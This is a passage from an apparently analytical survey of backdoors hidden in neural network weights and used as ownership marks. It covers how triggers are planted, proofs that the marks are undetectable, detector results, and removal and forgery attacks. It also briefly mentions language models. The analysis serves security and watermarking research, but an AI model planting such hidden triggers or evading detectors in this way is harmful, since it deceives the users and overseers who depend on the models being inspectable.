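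| Backdoored model, ordinary inputs | 99.31 | 52.83 |
| Backdoored model, triggered inputs | 6.62 | 45.30 |
| Backdoored model, inputs with random noise | 50.19 | 43.38 |

The cosine backdoor worked as the theory predicts. The key reversed nearly all of the network's answers, while random noise reduced its accuracy to chance. But the test cannot show that the backdoor is hidden, because the inputs have only two coordinates. Each row of the first layer is therefore a point on a plane, and anyone who plots the rows can see that they form stripes.

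Collins and colleagues later compared the weights and outputs of marked and honest cosine networks and found no statistical differences, whether the key occupied a small or a large share of the coordinates. This is better evidence than van Harskamp's, but it shows only that the tests they chose do not detect the backdoor. They did not try to reproduce the lattice argument, which is the only reason to expect stronger tests to fail too.

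Their work also shows that planting the backdoor takes no special software. The obvious way to generate the rows is to draw ordinary ones and keep those whose product with the key is close enough to a half-integer, but with a permitted error of 0.001, this discards about 499 of every 500 rows. Van Harskamp had avoided this waste by shifting each ordinary row to the nearest layer. Collins and colleagues derived a direct method that picks a layer at random, with the correct frequencies, and then a position within it.

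A backdoor with a hidden key can still have triggers that are easy to detect. *CryptoBackdoor*, CryptoAILab's code for a paper accepted at the 2026 KDD data-mining conference, includes a detector that flags an input if its largest entry exceeds a threshold. The detector runs on CIFAR-10 and the forest dataset Covertype. A thief could put such a filter in front of a stolen cosine network and block the owner's test without knowing the key.

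The ReLU results give no evidence that the key has any effect, since random noise lowered accuracy more than the trigger did. Even without the trigger, the network was barely better than random guessing. This is surprising because a network of this kind computes the length of its input, which is enough to recognise points inside a circle centred on the origin. The circle may have been centred elsewhere, since the thesis does not give its centre, or training may have failed to find a good threshold.

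Van Harskamp concludes that signature backdoors are a serious threat to almost any model if nobody examines its structure and weights. He considers the random-weight backdoors "generally unusable" because the networks they work in perform so poorly. His proposed future work therefore includes finding white-box undetectable backdoors for networks with several layers and for widely used designs such as transformers.

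## Sparse backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers (2026)

The proofs for the random-weight backdoors of 2022 do not apply to trained networks, whose weights have no known distribution. In May 2026, two groups published ways around this problem for ordinary image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues add noise to the trained weights and hide a sparse direction in the noise. Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction that the network has already learned. Both groups present their backdoors as attacks, and neither tested them as ownership marks.

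### A sparse direction under added noise

An image classifier such as ResNet-18 has an encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers called features, and one or more fully connected layers, which turn the features into a score for each class. ResNet-18 has 512 features and one fully connected layer. Each class has a column of 512 weights in that layer, and its score is the inner product of that column with the features. Choudhary and colleagues change only these columns.

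They compare two versions of a trained column w:

- the clean version, w + η;
- the marked version, w + η + ξs.

η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ in every entry. The secret direction s has length 1 and k non-zero entries, where k is at most the square root of the number of features (22 for ResNet-18). All the altered columns in a layer share s, but each has its own random coefficient ξ, with standard deviation σ.

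The trigger is a fixed pattern, found by gradient descent, that moves the features along s while changing each colour value by at most 24 out of 255. Moving the features a distance of 5 adds 5ξ to each class's score. If the coefficient ξ is 2 for the target class and −1 for the correct class, the target gains 15 points on the correct class. To make this reliable, Choudhary and colleagues draw all the coefficients first, then give the largest to the target class and the most negative ones to the classes that would otherwise respond most to s. In a network with several fully connected layers, each layer passes the signal to a new secret direction in the next.

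### The reduction to sparse PCA

Subtracting w from each column and dividing by τ leaves samples from N(0, I) for a clean network and from N(0, I + θssᵀ) for a marked one, with θ = σ²/τ². Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem that the ReLU backdoor of 2022 relies on. Choudhary and colleagues use this in Theorem 6.5 to show that a detector of marked networks could be turned into a solver for sparse PCA. Given a batch of samples of unknown origin, the solver does the following.

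1. Multiply each sample by τ and add it to one column of the trained network.
2. Run the detector on the resulting network.
3. Answer "hidden direction" if the detector reports a mark.

The network is clean if the samples are pure noise and marked if they contain a hidden direction. The proof still holds if the detector knows the original columns, because it subtracts them. To cover several layers, the proof replaces clean layers with marked ones one at a time.

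As before, θ must be much smaller than k√(log d / t), where d is now the number of features and t is the number of altered columns. The observer's advantage is again small but not negligible.

Under two more assumptions, the noise leaves the label unchanged on nearly all inputs. On those inputs, the trained network's highest score must exceed the next by at least some margin γ, and the noise must change the scores by less than γ/2. In tests, the noised and original networks agreed on 97.2 to 99.97 percent of pictures, and their accuracy differed by at most 0.24 percentage points.

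The proof has a gap at the network's last layer. The samples in the reduction arrive in random order, whereas the marker sorts the coefficients so that the target class gets the largest. The solver cannot reproduce this sorting without s, so its networks differ from the ones the marker would release. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the order is useless to anyone who does not know s, which is plausible but unproved. The gap matters because ResNet-18 and the vision transformer in their tests have no other fully connected layer.

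In the experiments, s is the average effect of the optimised trigger on the features rather than a random direction, so it tends to follow directions in which the encoder responds strongly. An observer has the same encoder and could run the same optimisation. Choudhary and colleagues reply that different starting points lead to different triggers, but they do not report how similar the resulting directions are.

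### Nine combinations of network and data

Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-Small on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). They then tried to remove the mark by fine-tuning the fully connected layers for 20 passes over about 390 to 730 clean pictures. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent. "Success" is the share of triggered pictures that the network assigned to the target class.

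| Network and data | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, marked | Success, original | Success, marked | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 80.2 | 74.1 | 0.3 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 1.8 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| ViT-Small, CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 18.6 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| ConvNet, SVHN | 91.1 | 85.2 | 28.6 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 94.3 | 85.2 | 0.9 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
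| ViT-Small, SVHN | 96.9 | 95.5 | 0.4 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| ConvNet, GTSRB | 88.7 | 80.8 | 11.6 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 94.4 | 87.4 | 2.8 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| ViT-Small, GTSRB | 98.0 | 97.6 | 1.2 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The vision transformer gives an owner the best results, with a small loss of accuracy and a mark that mostly survives. ResNet-18 gives the worst results, and the mark also disturbs its predictions on images without the trigger. This is probably because its ordinary features already point partly along s, with an average cosine of 0.27 to 0.31, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for the transformer.

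Fine-tuning was the only removal method tested. On SVHN, one pass over 730 images raised the marked ResNet-18's accuracy from 85.2 to 92.9 percent, and after 20 passes the trigger hardly worked. Removing a mark usually lowers accuracy, but here fine-tuning raised it, so a thief would have reason to fine-tune even without suspecting a mark.

Choudhary and colleagues also ran three detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on ten marked and ten noised networks for each combination. The share of networks flagged differed between the two groups by 12 percentage points on average. Chance explains a difference of that size, since a detector that flagged 30 percent of networks at random would show a difference of about 16 points on average. The two exceptions came from UNICORN, which flagged nine marked and four noised ResNet-18s on SVHN, and five marked and no noised transformers on GTSRB.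 All three detectors try to reconstruct a trigger, and none searches the weights for a sparse direction, so they do not test the theorem's claim.

### Marks too strong for the theorem

The theorem does not cover the networks in these experiments, because their marks are too strong. It requires the mark's strength, θ, to be much smaller than k√(log d / t), which is about 0.8k for ResNet-18 and ViT-Small with ten altered columns. In the experiments, θ ranged from 419k to 1,164k for ResNet-18 and from 337k to 660k for ViT-Small.

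Choudhary and colleagues argue that θ/k did not increase with layer width, which is compatible with the theorem's requirement as d tends to infinity. But the logarithm grows so slowly that, with ten columns, the limit would reach 419k only in a layer with about 10^760,000 features.

At these settings, an observer who has the original columns can easily find the mark, which is consistent with the theorem. In ResNet-18, the noise in a column has a length of about 23τ, while the secret component typically has a length of 96τ or more. The changes to the ten columns therefore lie almost along a single line, which principal component analysis would find. An observer who has only test pictures can also get a clue from the model's accuracy. Ten original ResNet-18s scored 94.3 percent on SVHN with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and noise alone did not change that, so a score of 85 percent looks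 suspicious. A thief seldom has the original columns, and the mark may be hard to find without them, but the theorem is not evidence of that.

An owner might get closer to the theorem's range by adding more noise. The transformer could tolerate more, since the average margin between its two highest scores was over 44 times the change that noise caused in nearly all pictures. Making the noise 20 times stronger without changing the mark would divide θ by 400, to between about 16 and 31, but θ should be well below the limit of about 15. The owner would therefore also need a weaker mark or a trigger that moves the features further, and nobody has tested whether such a mark works.

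### Strengthening a direction the network already has

Any network that can tell deer from horses has a direction in its features that leads from one class to the other. Moving a deer's features far enough in that direction makes the network classify the picture as a horse. Eggen and colleagues make the network more sensitive to movement in such a direction, so a smaller change to the picture has the same effect.

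1. Before training, they add a layer just before the output layer, with 512 outputs for ResNet18 and 768 for the Vision Transformer.
2. After training, they fit a simple linear classifier that separates two chosen classes by the added layer's outputs. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, with all but the largest entries set to zero, is the key ν.
3. They multiply the layer's weights by a matrix that would raise the variance along ν by θ if the weights were independent normal numbers with equal variance.
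4. They merge the added layer into the output layer by multiplying the two sets of weights. The merge requires dropping any nonlinear step between them.
5. They use up to 500 pictures of the source class to find a faint, smooth pattern that moves the features along ν.

The finished network has the usual architecture and differs from its unmarked version only in the output layer. Step 3 is an approximation because trained weights are not independent. Eggen and colleagues justify this approximation by the results.

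To detect the mark, an observer must decide whether the network is more sensitive along ν than training alone would have made it. Eggen and colleagues express this as a choice between two distributions of weights, with covariance S for normally trained networks and S′ + θννᵀ for marked ones. They assume the observer knows θ and ν, because anyone can estimate ν from pictures of the two classes. But nobody knows S or S′, and training also creates directions of high variance, so an unusually large variance along ν may come from ordinary training.

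Eggen and colleagues conjecture that, for some settings, no practical test can answer this question usefully. They do not prove this or derive it from another hard problem, and they cannot say which values of θ are small enough. They also assume that the observer has no clean model for comparison and cannot train one. That may be true of a client who pays for training because they lack the data or computers, but a thief may have both.

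Clean models can help a great deal in detecting ordinary backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the weight changes in a suspect language model with those in clean fine-tuned models, and flags the suspect if its score exceeds the highest score among the clean models. This method caught every backdoor tested in three small language models. The original score also flagged two of six clean models, but after a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. One threshold was based on a single clean model. The paper also did not test the kinds of backdoors built by Choudhary and colleagues or by Eggen and colleagues, so the method might fail on those.

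### Pruning, clipping and weight noise

Eggen and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, dataset and pair of classes. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and three medical collections of blood cells (BloodMNIST), skin lesions (DermaMNIST) and tissue samples (PathMNIST). The trigger worked on 85 to 100 percent of source-class pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 3 percentage points in the Vision Transformer but by up to 9 in ResNet18.

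They then tried to remove the mark by pruning, clipping (limiting the largest weights) and adding Gaussian noise to the weights. They stopped each attack when accuracy had dropped by 5 percent. The table gives success rates in percent for half of the combinations, chosen to show the range.

| Network, source and target | Unmarked | Marked | After pruning | After clipping | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
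| ResNet18, basophil to eosinophil | 19 | 96 | 100 | 73 | 89 |
| ResNet18, erythroblast to basophil | 49 | 90 | 66 | 54 | 55 |
| ResNet18, ship to truck | 33 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 85 |
| ResNet18, lymphocytes to debris | 27 | 88 | 99 | 35 | 68 |
| Transformer, basophil to eosinophil | 0 | 89 | 75 | 92 | 93 |
| Transformer, lymphocyte to monocyte | 25 | 98 | 44 | 78 | 71 |
| Transformer, automobile to truck | 91 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
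| Transformer, fat tissue to background | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Eggen and colleagues conclude that none of the attacks neutralises the backdoor without ruining the model. This is mostly right for a saboteur, who cares how often the trigger works, but an owner needs it to work more often than it would on an unmarked network. Clipping nearly erased that difference for two of the marks in ResNet18. Afterwards, the trigger worked 54 percent of the time for erythroblasts, compared with 49 percent on an unmarked network, and 35 percent for lymphocytes, compared with 27. For automobiles and fat tissue, the difference was small even before clipping.

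They also fine-tuned the networks for five passes, with and without pruning first, and report that the backdoor's success rate stayed high. They expect more fine-tuning to remove the backdoor eventually, because enough passes amount to retraining.

Neither of two detection methods found the target class reliably. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that an unusually small pattern can trigger, identified the target in fewer than half of the runs for each of the 16 combinations. SmoothInv reconstructs a trigger from noisy copies of a single picture. The triggers it produced often worked for the wrong classes too, even though the experimenters helped it by supplying pictures of the source class. This fits the theory that every class already has directions leading to it.

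The defence tests all used θ = 0.1. For basophils and eosinophils in ResNet18, a separate test gave 88 percent success at θ = 0.025 and 24 percent at 0.01, with no loss of accuracy at either value. An owner could therefore use a much weaker mark for that pair. The weaker mark should also be harder to detect, though it might not survive the same attacks.

### The dispute over the noised model

Eggen and colleagues object that Choudhary and colleagues prove undetectability by comparing the marked network with a noised copy of the original, which is the wrong standard because such copies do not occur naturally.

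Choudhary and colleagues do not mention this criticism, but they defend the choice in their paper. Someone who downloads a model does not know the training procedure, the random choices or the order of the data, so there is no single distribution of clean models to compare it with. A sound detector should accept every model that does its task and has no backdoor, including a noised one. If the detector cannot tell marked models from noised ones, it must flag both at about the same rate.

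This defence depends on Choudhary and colleagues' strict definition of soundness. Under that definition, a model repository that rejects every network with signs of added noise has an unsound detector, even if honest developers never add noise and so never have an upload rejected. Eggen and colleagues are therefore right that the theorem does not show that a saboteur's model would pass for an ordinary one.

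The objection matters much less for ownership, because the owner decides what an ordinary release looks like. A company could announce that it adds noise to all its classifiers, marked or not. The noise would then be part of the honest training procedure, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.24 points in these tests. Kalavasis and colleagues changed the standard of comparison in the same way with obfuscation, which is far less practical. A thief also cannot reject a noised model as a repository can, because the thief would then have no model. The excessive values of θ would still be a problem.

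Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof relies on ReLU units, whereas many modern networks use smoother ones such as GELU. The objection applies mainly to the theorem about passing the trigger's signal through several layers. In a network with a single fully connected layer, the signal has no further units to pass through. The reduction to sparse PCA does not involve the units. The bound on the effect of the noise requires only that a ReLU never magnify the difference between two inputs, and a GELU magnifies it by at most about 13 percent.

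### Can a direction that every network has identify an owner?

A backdoor made by strengthening a natural direction is durable in that a thief cannot delete the direction without damaging the classifier. But the thief can remove the watermark just by returning the direction to its normal strength. At that strength, the direction does not identify who trained the network, because every competent classifier of the same classes has a similar one.

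It also makes forgery easy. Anyone with a copy of the marked network can find ν from pictures of the two classes and compute their own trigger, which should work about as well as the owner's. Unlike a thief's signature key, this trigger would also work on the owner's original model, so only the dates of the commitments could settle an ownership dispute.

An honest competitor is also at risk of being falsely accused. The trigger for automobiles changed 91 percent of the transformer's labels before Eggen and colleagues had marked the network. The trigger fits that network best, so it would probably succeed less often on a network that someone else trained. Neither group tested its triggers on independently trained networks, so an owner cannot say how often the evidence would lead to a false accusation.

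A judge could check one of the owner's choices, the pair of classes. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs. If the owner commits to one in advance, the probability that it is the most sensitive pair in the suspect network by chance is about one in 90, assuming all pairs are equally likely. Marking several pairs would give stronger evidence but might reduce accuracy further.

The random direction used by Choudhary and colleagues would be better evidence, because there is no reason to expect an unmarked network to be sensitive to it. In seven of their nine combinations, the trigger worked on less than 12 percent of pictures in the unmarked network. In the other two, it worked on 18.6 and 28.6 percent, and the results varied widely between runs. An owner should therefore test each trigger on the unmarked network and discard any that already works. Like the cosine key, both groups' triggers are the same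 in every test, so a thief can learn them from logged queries.

### Replacing the last layer

Neither group tested what may be the easiest attack, which is to replace the last layer. Choudhary and colleagues' mark in ResNet-18 occupies 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights, all in the last layer, and Eggen and colleagues also change only the output layer. A thief could delete this layer, keep the encoder and train a new last layer on labelled pictures, or on pictures that the stolen network has labelled. This should take little data and computing, because the encoder contains most of what the network learned in its original training. The new layer would have no component along the random direction s except by accident, and a natural direction would return to roughly its normal strength.

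They did not test model extraction either. A new network trained on the stolen network's outputs for ordinary pictures would learn a direction between deer and horses, but not necessarily the extra sensitivity. It would have little chance to learn a random direction that ordinary pictures hardly use. Neither group fine-tuned a whole network for long on a large dataset, as a thief with a new use for it might do.

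All the networks were small by current standards. Choudhary and colleagues note that their theorem does not depend on the task, so it would also apply to the last layer of a language model. Suppose a model has 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each with its own column. With 64 non-zero entries in s, marking every column would require θ to be well below 0.8, because each column gives an observer another sample. Marking only ten columns would raise the limit to about 58. The owner would also need a trigger made of words that moves the features far enough along s, and Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether such triggers exist.

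## A backdoor that serves as a proof of ownership (2026)

The sparse backdoors of May 2026 are attacks, but Bogdanov and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, suggest that an owner could also use them to prove who trained a model. They state a theorem about this use. The trainer hides a secret pattern in the network's random first layer. Adding this pattern to any input leaves the output almost exactly as it was, while adding an unrelated pattern of the same strength changes it. In most earlier backdoors, by contrast, a small change to the input flips the output.

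### Planting the pattern

The first layer multiplies an input x, a list of n numbers, by a table A of random weights with m rows and n columns. Since m is smaller than n, the layer compresses the input. An honest trainer draws every weight from the standard normal distribution and keeps it fixed during training, as in the random-feature networks that Goldwasser and colleagues backdoored in 2022. A trainer who wants to watermark the model draws the weights in A differently.

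1. The trainer picks the key z, a list of n random signs, each +1 or −1.
2. For each row, the trainer draws a target b from the part of a normal distribution with variance n that lies between −κ√n and κ√n, where κ is a tiny number.
3. The trainer draws the row from the standard normal distribution, subject to the condition that its inner product with z equals b.

An ordinary row's product with z is typically about √n, so κ measures how much smaller the marked rows' products are. Step 3 needs no search, because the trainer can draw an ordinary row and shift every entry by the same small amount, up or down according to z. Here is an example with four inputs and b = 0.

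| | Entries | Inner product with z |
|---|---|---|
| Key z | +1, −1, −1, +1 | |
| Ordinary row | 0.90, −0.40, 1.30, 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Marked row | 0.85, −0.35, 1.35, 0.15 | 0.00 |

Each entry moves by 0.05, a quarter of the original product. In a row of a million weights, the typical shift is only 0.001.

Every row of A now has a product near zero with z, so Az is almost zero and A(x + z) = Ax + Az is almost equal to Ax. The later layers therefore receive almost the same numbers for x and x + z, and return almost the same output. In a greyscale picture with levels from 0 to 255, adding z makes each pixel one level lighter or darker.

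### Three constraints on the network

The proofs apply only to networks that meet three conditions.

- The first layer is a compressing table of normal random weights, which training leaves alone. Random compression of this kind roughly preserves the distances between inputs, so a trainer could have an honest reason to use it.
- The rest of the network, taken as one function, is bi-Lipschitz. This means that the distance between two outputs is at least α′ times and at most β′ times the distance between the corresponding first-layer results.
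- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

The upper limit β′ keeps the owner's two outputs close together, and the lower limit α′ stops later layers from creating coincidences that anyone could find. An ordinary ReLU violates the lower limit because it turns every negative number into zero, so Bogdanov and colleagues use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope such as 0.01. Later layers also must not compress their inputs, which rules out a normal ten-class classifier because it has only ten final outputs. The construction therefore suits embedding models, which turn each picture into a long list of numbers so that similar pictures get nearby lists.

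Without the third condition, the vector x could not serve as a secret, because anyone can find fractional vectors with Ax = 0 by solving m equations in more than m unknowns. The problem becomes hard only when the entries must be whole numbers of limited size.

### Counting the possible keys

A marked table does not have exactly the same distribution as an honest one. Let N(A) be the number of sign vectors whose products with all the rows of A lie within κ√n of zero. The marking procedure could have produced A from any of these vectors, so it is more likely to produce tables that have many of them. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the probability density of a marked table is its honest density multiplied by N(A) and divided by the average of N.

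Suppose half of all honest tables had 90 such vectors and the other half had 110. The marking procedure would produce a table with 110 vectors 55 percent of the time instead of 50. An observer with enough time to count the vectors would have an advantage of 5 percentage points in telling marked tables from honest ones. If every table had the same number of vectors, no observer could tell them apart.

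The proof therefore has to show that N varies little. On average, an honest table has 2ⁿφᵐ of these vectors, where φ is the probability that a standard normal number lies within κ of zero. This average drops below one when κ is much smaller than 2^(−n/m), so the theorem requires κ to be at least about that size. At that size, the average of N² exceeds the square of N's average by a fraction of order (m/n)·log(n/m), plus a term that vanishes quickly as m grows. So no observer, even with unlimited computing time, has an advantage much greater than √(m/n).

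The variation in N comes mainly from pairs of sign vectors that are nearly unrelated. A pair of similar vectors contributes more, because a table that sends one of them close to zero tends to do the same to the other. Each nearly unrelated pair contributes very little, but there are vastly more of them.

A simple test, summing the squares of all the weights, achieves an advantage of order √(m/n), so the theorem cannot be improved much. A marked row has almost no component along z, which lowers its sum by about 1. Over the whole table the sum falls by about m, compared with chance variation of about √(2mn). The advantage shrinks as the layer compresses more, but it never becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues' "statistical undetectability" is therefore weaker than the usual definition in this respect, though it holds against observers with unlimited time.

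### Strength and the two-query test

Their Theorem 7 combines this result with a comparison between the owner and everyone else. The strength of the backdoor is the smallest distance that an efficient outsider can achieve between the outputs for two different inputs, divided by the largest distance between the outputs for x and x + z. Theorem 7 puts the strength at or above the order of

αᵈ · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1)).

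Here α is the slope of the leaky ReLUs, d is the number of layers, γ limits how unevenly each later layer stretches its input, and ε is any positive constant.

The proof shows that an outsider who succeeds also solves a hard problem. If an outsider finds two inputs with very close outputs, the lower limit α′ implies that their first-layer results are also close. The difference between the two inputs is then a vector of small whole numbers that A sends almost to zero. Bogdanov and colleagues base their claim that nobody can find such vectors efficiently on the hardness of learning with errors.

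Theorem 1 is the version for proving ownership. A judge receives z, queries the model on the all-zero input and on z, and accepts the claim if the two outputs are close enough. The owner always passes, while an efficient forger passes with only negligible probability, even if the forger knows every weight of the marked model. Because the judge needs only two queries, the owner can make the claim against a service that keeps its weights private.

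In practice, −1 is not a valid pixel value, so the judge would compare a mid-grey picture with the same picture plus z. The service would also have to return numerical outputs. If it returned only the label "boot", almost any faint pattern would leave the answer unchanged, so the test would show nothing. Even a successful test shows only that the claimant knows a key to the first layer. As with the cosine backdoor, someone who only supplied the random numbers could pass.

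### The theorem at two sizes

Bogdanov and colleagues built one complete network, for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network's first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. The table below compares this size with a much larger layer. Its figures were calculated for this report by putting the sizes into the paper's formulas and ignoring constants, which the paper leaves unspecified.

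| | m = 256, n = 784 | m = 1,000, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| √(m/n) | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Advantage of the sum-of-squares test | 16 points | 0.9 points |
| 2^(n/m) | 8 | 10³⁰¹ |
| 2^(n/m) / √(nm) | 0.02 | 3 × 10²⁹⁶ |

For the Fashion-MNIST network, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Its upper bound on an observer's advantage is more than 50 points, and its bound on strength is below 1 even before the leaky ReLUs reduce it by a factor of 100 per layer. At the larger size, ten such layers would remove only 20 of the strength bound's 296 digits.

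No ordinary computer format could store a mark that strong, because each weight would need more than 1,000 binary digits. Rounding to the usual 32-bit format alone makes the owner's result about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of what a random sign vector gives. An owner would choose κ of about that size. This choice also meets the undetectability condition, because larger values of κ are easier to hide.

The Fashion-MNIST network shows that the three constraints allow useful learning. A linear classifier applied to its embeddings was about 89 percent accurate, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models. To make the trigger more visible, the experimenters added a multiple of z and compressed the pictures into a narrower range of greys to keep every pixel valid, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5 percent. They illustrate the backdoor with a picture of an ankle boot. Adding the pattern moves its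 embedding much less than switching to a picture of another boot does. For an ownership claim, the better comparison would be the same boot with an unrelated pattern of equal strength.

### Searching for a rival key

In a separate experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a key in single tables with 100 columns and tried to find other vectors that work as well. Two of the search methods come from *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025).

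The Cool method goes through the columns of A one at a time, adding each to a running total or subtracting it, whichever leaves the total shorter. The chosen signs form the rival key. The total's length settles near 0.63m however many columns there are, whereas random signs give about √(mn). KernelRound starts from a random fractional vector x with Ax = 0 and replaces each entry with its sign. A third, cruder method picks the shortest column of the table.

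The paper labels its results as the length of Az, but they match the construction only if they are that length divided by √n and by the length of z. With κ = 10⁻⁹, the predicted values for the owner's key are then 1.8, 2.6 and 3.2 times 10⁻¹⁰, close to the published ones. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the expected result for random signs on the same scale.

| Rows (m) | Owner's key | Shortest column | Cool, best of 100 | KernelRound, best of 100 | Random signs |
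|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The owner's key beats the best rival by a factor of more than 100 million in every row. But these tables are far outside the range covered by the theorem, which requires κ to be at least about 0.001, 0.03 and 0.1 respectively. A table of this size generated without a planted key would almost certainly have no key as good as the owner's, so an observer with unlimited time could recognise the mark. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this but think it plausible that efficient observers cannot recognise it. Their evidence is that the rows passed a standard test of normality, but a test that examines one row at a time cannot detect a direction that all the rows share.

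The fourth method they tried is LLL, the classic form of lattice reduction, which sets a lower limit on κ. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) proves that LLL finds a sign vector in polynomial time if the vector is hidden exactly in a random subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole space. In tests with up to 50 columns and three rows for every ten columns, LLL failed to find the key when κ was at least 10^(−m/3). Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to defeat LLL in larger tables for any κ.

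That seems too optimistic, because LLL can work with exact whole numbers and stronger lattice methods exist. By a rough estimate, the planted key is the shortest vector of its lattice in all three tables, and current programs can find shortest vectors in 100 dimensions. The measured strength of about 10⁹ therefore reflects the methods tried and is weak evidence of security against a thief with good lattice software, so an owner would need many more columns.

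A gap also remains between the proofs and the known attacks. The lattice argument rules out results about √m times smaller than those of Cool, and nobody has an efficient method or a general proof of hardness for the range in between.

### Changing the stolen network

Theorem 1 applies to the model as its trainer released it. Bogdanov and colleagues prove nothing about a model that a thief has altered before the test, and they did not test any removal methods, so the estimates below do not come from their paper.

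Retraining the later layers does not remove the mark. The first layer's outputs for x and x + z are almost identical, so the final outputs can differ by at most β′ times the length of Az, where β′ now describes the retrained layers. The owner's pair still coincides if a thief fine-tunes these layers for a new task or replaces the last one, changes that would probably remove the sparse backdoors of Choudhary and colleagues. But retraining might break the lower limit α′, in which case other people could find coincidences too and the owner's would be weaker evidence.

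The thief can add random noise to A instead. Noise whose standard deviation is σ times that of the weights raises the owner's result to σ√(m/n) on the scale of the table above. The owner's result equals the best rival's when σ is about 9 percent for 10 rows, 20 percent for 20 rows and 24 percent for 30 rows. The owner's advantage shrinks gradually, and at 1 percent noise the owner's key still does 100 times better than random signs. In the cosine network, 5 percent noise erased the mark.

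For larger tables, Cool's result of 0.63m puts the crossing point at σ = 0.63√(m/n), which is 36 percent for the Fashion-MNIST layer but only 2 percent for the layer with a million inputs. A smaller ratio m/n hides the mark better but also lets weaker noise cancel the owner's advantage. Rounding the weights to 8 bits, a common way to save memory, adds noise of about 1 percent, which is half the amount needed to cancel that advantage in the million-input layer.

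An owner who fixed the key in advance has an easier task, because the key only has to do better than chance, not better than the best key a search could find. If the thief adds noise as large as the weights to a table with 256 rows, the owner's key would give about 71 percent of the result for random signs, and chance variation is only about 4 percent. A judge could still recognise the mark, although noise that strong would badly damage the network.

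A thief can do better by adding noise only in directions where ordinary pictures barely vary. Suppose that clothing pictures vary almost entirely within half of the 784 directions. Adding noise five times as large as the weights to the other half would barely change the embeddings of real pictures, once the thief had corrected for their average. But z is random, so about half of its squared length lies in the noisy directions. The owner's key would give 96 percent of the result for random signs, which is too close to chance to prove ownership.

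The thief could also leave the weights alone and blur each incoming picture, replacing each pixel with the average of the three-by-three block around it. The network would then no longer receive the exact pattern z, and the owner's key would give about 94 percent of the result expected by chance, again within ordinary variation for 256 rows.

Finally, the thief can replace A with a new random table, as in the cosine network, and train the later layers to reproduce the stolen network's embeddings. This requires pictures and computing time but no labels.

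### A second key in an altered copy

A thief can also plant their own key. They pick a sign vector z′ and shift the rows of the stolen table, as the owner did, until A′z′ is zero. This changes the weights by about 1/√n of their size, or 3.6 percent for 784 inputs and 0.1 percent for a million. Theorem 1 does not rule this out, because it covers only forgers who must find a key for the original table.

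The edit also disturbs the owner's key slightly, because two random sign vectors are never quite perpendicular. The next table gives the results for 784 inputs as a fraction of what random signs would give.

| Key | Owner's original | Thief's altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's z | almost 0 | 0.036 |
| Thief's z′ | about 1 | 0 |

Both keys do far better than chance on the altered copy, and the thief's does better. A judge who preferred the smaller number would side with the thief. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019) found that the marking methods of the time could not resolve such conflicts, and it repeated a lesson from earlier work on image watermarking that a robust mark does not necessarily prove ownership.

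The usual remedy is a dated commitment, which *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) also requires for language model fingerprints. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) argues that the earlier of two valid claims should win, because a forger needs the owner's model before they can make a key for it.

That reasoning fails for collision keys. A sign vector does not depend on any model, so a dishonest claimant could commit to z′ today, plant it in a network that someone else trains next year, and have the earlier date. *MeMark* (2026), which marks a different kind of network, requires a commitment that binds the key to one specific set of weights. This rule prevents the attack because the claimant cannot commit to weights that do not exist yet.

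The committed original also lets the judge test each key on both versions. The thief's key fails on the owner's original, while the owner's key still works on the thief's copy, so the thief's key must have come later. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) settles disputes similarly, by checking who can produce both the unmarked original and a version with a single mark. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) argues that a thief will lose because they cannot produce a working model without the owner's mark.

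The second test doesn't catch a thief who first erases z with well-placed noise and then plants z′. According to the same 2021 paper, such a thief would have no reason to start a dispute, since they could just use the cleaned model. But the owner might start one, and would then have to ask the judge to compare the copy's first layer with the committed weights, a comparison that doesn't require a backdoor.

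### Proving the key exists without showing it

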